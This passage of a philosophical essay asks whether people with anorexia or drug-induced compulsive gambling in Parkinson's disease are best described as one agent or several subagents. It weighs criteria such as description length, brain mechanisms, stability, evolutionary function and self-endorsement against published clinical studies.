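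So endorsement can divide one patient into two and leave another whole, even if they eat the same meals and have the same brain activity. It can also give different answers for one person at different times. *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission* reports on patients in hospital for eating disorders, 46 of whom at first denied that they needed to be there. Within two weeks, 17 of the 30 adults in this group had changed their minds, but only 3 of the 16 patients under 18 had. This suggests that a patient's considered view can change a lot in two weeks, although agreeing that one needs to be in hospital isn't the same as disowning the illness.

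Treatment may produce part of the change. In a technique called externalisation, therapists encourage patients to talk about the illness as something separate from themselves. Skolnick and colleagues' participants often resisted this at first, and Rosie compared it to "cutting an arm off". Later, many found that it reduced their guilt and helped their families stop fighting them. Those are good reasons to use the technique, but because therapists encourage this way of talking, the participants' later reports of two selves are weaker evidence that there were two selves before treatment.

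Brain and behavioural evidence currently favours a single decision-maker. Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2026), in *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice*, compared 30 patients with 29 healthy volunteers as they made 210 choices between pairs of foods. They modelled each choice as a person gathering evidence about the two options until it reached a threshold. Patients seemed to decide in the same way as the volunteers, but with different inputs. Deliberation involved the hippocampus in the volunteers, and both the hippocampus and the striatum in the patients. A single decision-maker is the simplest reading of the data, but two agents remain possible, because a contest between a part that wants to eat and a part that wants to restrict could also look like evidence building up towards a threshold.

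The wish to restrict food can also outlast the brain activity that seemed to explain it. The review *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa* describes patients whose striatal activity no longer differed from healthy people's after they regained weight, although their food choices hadn't changed. Their illness had gone if we identify it with the unusual activity, but not if we identify it with a pattern of choice that survives a large change in the body. A habit could survive too, so the pattern's survival doesn't show that the part has aims.

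Evolutionary history adds little. Breton and Kaufmann (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on the genetics of anorexia nervosa*, found signs of recent natural selection in gene variants linked to the illness. They mention that such genes might have helped people stay active while food was scarce, or helped women postpone having children until conditions improved. *Evolutionary Psychology of Eating Disorders* describes a competing theory in which anorexia results from manipulation by others. But selection for the variants doesn't show that selection favoured anorexia, because several of the genes with the strongest signs of selection also affect sleep and could have spread for that reason.

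### Gambling that starts with a prescription

Parkinson's disease impairs movement, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In a study of more than 3,000 patients that Penn Medicine describes, 17.1% of those taking dopamine agonists had such a disorder, compared with 6.9% of other patients. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* describes a study of 411 patients in which about 45% developed one of these disorders within five years. Compulsive gambling alone is rarer. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports that it affects 1.7% to 6.1% of people with Parkinson's, compared with 0.9% to 2.5% of the general public over a lifetime.

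Suppose Martin has never gambled. On day 1,000 of a 2,000-day record he starts taking one of these drugs, and on day 1,400 he stops. He bets on 300 of the 400 days in between and on no others. A model with one constant rate of betting needs about 1,220 bits to list the days. A model that allows his aims to change on those two dates needs about 325, plus roughly 20 bits to specify the dates by Orseau and colleagues' method. The shortest description therefore includes the period when he took the drug. But it could attribute the betting either to a separate subagent present for those 400 days or to one agent who valued betting more during that time, and the two versions are about equally long.

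Martin looks more like one agent when judged by mechanism. Callesen, Hansen and colleagues (2013), in *Dopaminergic and Clinical Correlates of Pathological Gambling in Parkinson’s Disease*, scanned a patient who gambled compulsively and found signs of dopamine release in the left ventral striatum during a gambling task. Kable and Glimcher had found that activity in the ventral striatum tracks the value a person puts on delayed money. One patient is very little evidence, but if others are similar, Martin's gambling relies on the same system as his ordinary wants. An evolutionary criterion would also favor counting him as one agent, because natural selection can't have produced a part for gambling in response to dopamine agonists. His gambling would count as a drug-induced malfunction of his reward system.

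Stability is harder to apply. Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, write that reducing or stopping dopamine agonists improves these symptoms. If Martin's urge to gamble disappears when he stops taking the drug and his other aims stay the same, the urge is clearly separable from them. But it is also less stable, because it depends on the drug. One could therefore count it as a separate part of him or deny that it was ever a lasting part.

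Stopping the drug doesn't always have such a clear effect. Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, interviewed nine Parkinson's patients with compulsive sexual behaviour. All nine still had the problem when assessed, including four who had stopped taking the suspected drug, although one of those four no longer had it according to the clinical notes. Individual reports of gambling are also often hard to interpret. Wang, Lu and Xun (2021), in *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, describe treating a 28-year-old woman by stopping the dopamine agonist and starting several other drugs.

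The drug may also strengthen something that was already there. *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson’s disease patients* compared 32 patients who reported compulsive behaviour with 32 who took equivalent doses but reported none. The affected patients more often said they had been sensation seekers before the disease. If Martin had always had a mild taste for risk, a drug that turned it into a compulsion wouldn't have given him a new aim.

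Of the 43 people with new or worse compulsive behaviour who answered Wolfschlag and colleagues' questionnaire, 24 had noticed a link with their medication. Only 21 had told their clinic, and clinic staff had asked only six. A patient can notice what causes a desire without disowning it, but one of Tayim and colleagues' patients came close to doing both. He said that he was interested in things he had never been interested in before, and that outside a massage parlour, "I had to fight with myself". He sounds like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Someone who gambles might not disown the desire, especially while winning.

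| Criterion | Anorexia | Gambling on a dopamine agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | probably one agent who values food unusually | one agent or two, with a change when the drug starts and stops |
| Separate mechanisms | one decision process with different inputs | probably one reward system, altered by a drug |
| Stability | the wish to restrict can survive weight gain | the urge often fades without the drug, while other aims remain |
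| Evolutionary function | no agreed function | a malfunction, not a part |
| Endorsement | one self for some patients, two for others | two for a patient who disowns the urge |

In both columns, the endorsement criterion can yield two selves where the brain evidence suggests one. But deciding what to do is usually much easier in Martin's case. His gambling has a known cause that began on a known date, and his family can remember what he cared about before. His doctor will probably reduce the drug if his movement allows it, whichever account of his parts is right. Breton and Kaufmann put the median age at which restrictive eating disorders begin at 12, when most of a person's adult values haven't formed. A woman who has been ill for ten years has no earlier adult self to consult.

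### Predicting a choice and deciding whose it is

Muratore and colleagues' model may help predict which of two snacks a patient will choose, but it doesn't show whether she really wants to refuse the richer one. Many psychiatrists think she doesn't. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* reports a survey in which 72% agreed that refusing treatment is due to the illness and doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes.

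Using a division to decide whose wishes count can do harm even when the division is reasonable. One of Voswinkel and colleagues' participants said that her parents blamed the eating disorder for anything she said that they didn't like, although some of it was what she really wanted. Another felt that her father wrongly saw the disorder in all kinds of things she did. If Ana's friend comes to think of her as a planner and a craver, the friend could start attributing any inconvenient request to the craver.

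People can sometimes agree on what to do without settling how to divide a person into subagents. In *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues report that all 29 women they interviewed thought doctors should override a refusal of treatment when necessary to save a life, although the women differed about whether the illness was part of who they were. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were later grateful for it. Their agreement was limited to cases where life was in danger. Only two thought formal compulsion was useful early in the illness, and most thought recovery needed some cooperation from the patient. Most of the women were in treatment at the time, so the interviews are weaker evidence about people who avoid it.

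### Whether the facts are enough

A drug caused Martin's urge to gamble, and the urge goes away without the drug, but these facts alone may not settle whether the urge was his own. Dopamine drugs can also lead people to spend far more time on hobbies, and one of Tayim and colleagues' patients took to painting and playing music compulsively. Suppose Martin had painted on those 300 days instead of gambling. The dates, the dose and the dopamine could all be the same, but his family might say that he had finally found himself. If they would call the gambling foreign and the painting his own, the drug's causal role can't be their reason.

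Martin disowns the gambling and would welcome the painting. Those are facts about him, but treating his approval as decisive is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. The assumption is easy to overlook because almost everyone shares it and almost nobody thinks that Martin's gambling is good for him. It is easier to notice in cases of anorexia. *The ability to value* points out that patients who refuse food often pass the usual tests of capacity to make medical decisions. Some commentators therefore call an extreme preference for thinness a pathological value, but the paper objects that clinicians shouldn't decide which values are correct. It proposes considering a patient's ability to value instead. People may find it easier to agree about that ability than about thinness, but someone still has to decide how much of it is enough.

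Facts about the patient's reasoning matter too. *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (2013), which also draws on interviews with young women who have anorexia, argues that anxiety can dominate their beliefs, so that a patient's actual grounds for a decision differ from the reasons she gives. Such evidence could show that a patient's stated endorsement isn't what motivates her, but not how much weight to give the anxiety, since that is also hers.

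### How often the criteria agree

The criteria probably converge on simple appetites. Ana's hunger makes her behaviour easier to predict, depends on fairly distinctive processes in the body, persists when she changes jobs, evolved to get her fed, and is something she is happy to have. Few people would want a theory to establish that hunger is a part of her. The criteria agree less often when someone needs help, because people in that position often disown something that an ordinary mechanism produces.

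Agreement between some of the criteria is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a mechanism works independently of the rest of the brain, changes elsewhere tend not to affect it, and a model that describes it separately is often shorter. Brevity, modularity and stability can therefore agree because of a single fact about the brain, so treating them as independent evidence would count that fact three times. Endorsement is more independent, but not fully, because people learn about brain scans and evolution and may describe themselves accordingly.

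### Letting one criterion propose and another choose

One compromise is to have neuroscientists propose the parts and let the person choose which of them to endorse. Ana wouldn't have to identify the parts herself, and she would have a say that a brain scan alone can't give her, but the proposed parts may mean nothing to her. Muratore and colleagues' evidence suggests that the candidates in anorexia would be something like a contribution from the hippocampus and a contribution from the striatum, and a patient who feels two selves inside her has no way to tell which contribution is the real her.

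Starting with the patient creates the opposite problem. She proposes a division between herself and her anorexia, but the neuroscientist looks for two decision-makers and finds one. The combined procedure therefore rules out a division that may have been helping her recover.

Hope and colleagues suggest a more modest combination. According to The Hastings Center, they don't think distinguishing a real self from the illness is enough by itself to justify treating someone against her will. But they say clinicians should follow a patient's views over time, and that a persistent inner conflict may be enough. This uses stability to check endorsement, which seems sensible when people change their minds within two weeks. It helps less with a patient who identifies with the illness throughout, as Rosie did when she told her parents "this is who I am". She could be in just as much danger without reporting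 any conflict.

The order in which we apply the criteria can determine the answer. When Ana compared her three accounts two at a time, her judgements went in a circle. Suppose we first use another criterion to remove the account that does worst on it, and Ana then chooses between the remaining two. The removals below are plausible, but different facts about Ana could change them.

| Applied first | Account it removes | Ana then chooses |
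|---|---|---|
| separate mechanisms | planner and craver | one agent with poor foresight |
| stability under ordinary changes | one agent with poor foresight | three drives |
| shortest description | three drives | planner and craver |

Ana's judgements are the same in every row and she always has the final say, but whoever chooses the first criterion still determines what she decides.

Weighing all the criteria together removes the effect of the order in which they are applied, but makes the result depend on the weights. For example, if we score each account out of ten for how well it matches Ana's brain and for how well she recognises herself in it, which account comes out ahead can depend on how much each score counts.

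| Account | Match with her brain | Her recognition |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with poor foresight | 8 | 3 |
| Planner and craver | 2 | 9 |
| Three drives | 7 | 5 |

If the brain score gets less than about 44% of the weight, the division into planner and craver has the highest total. If the brain score gets more than about 67%, the single agent does. In between, the three drives have the highest total, although they come first on neither score alone. At equal weights, they get 6 points and the other two get 5.5 each.
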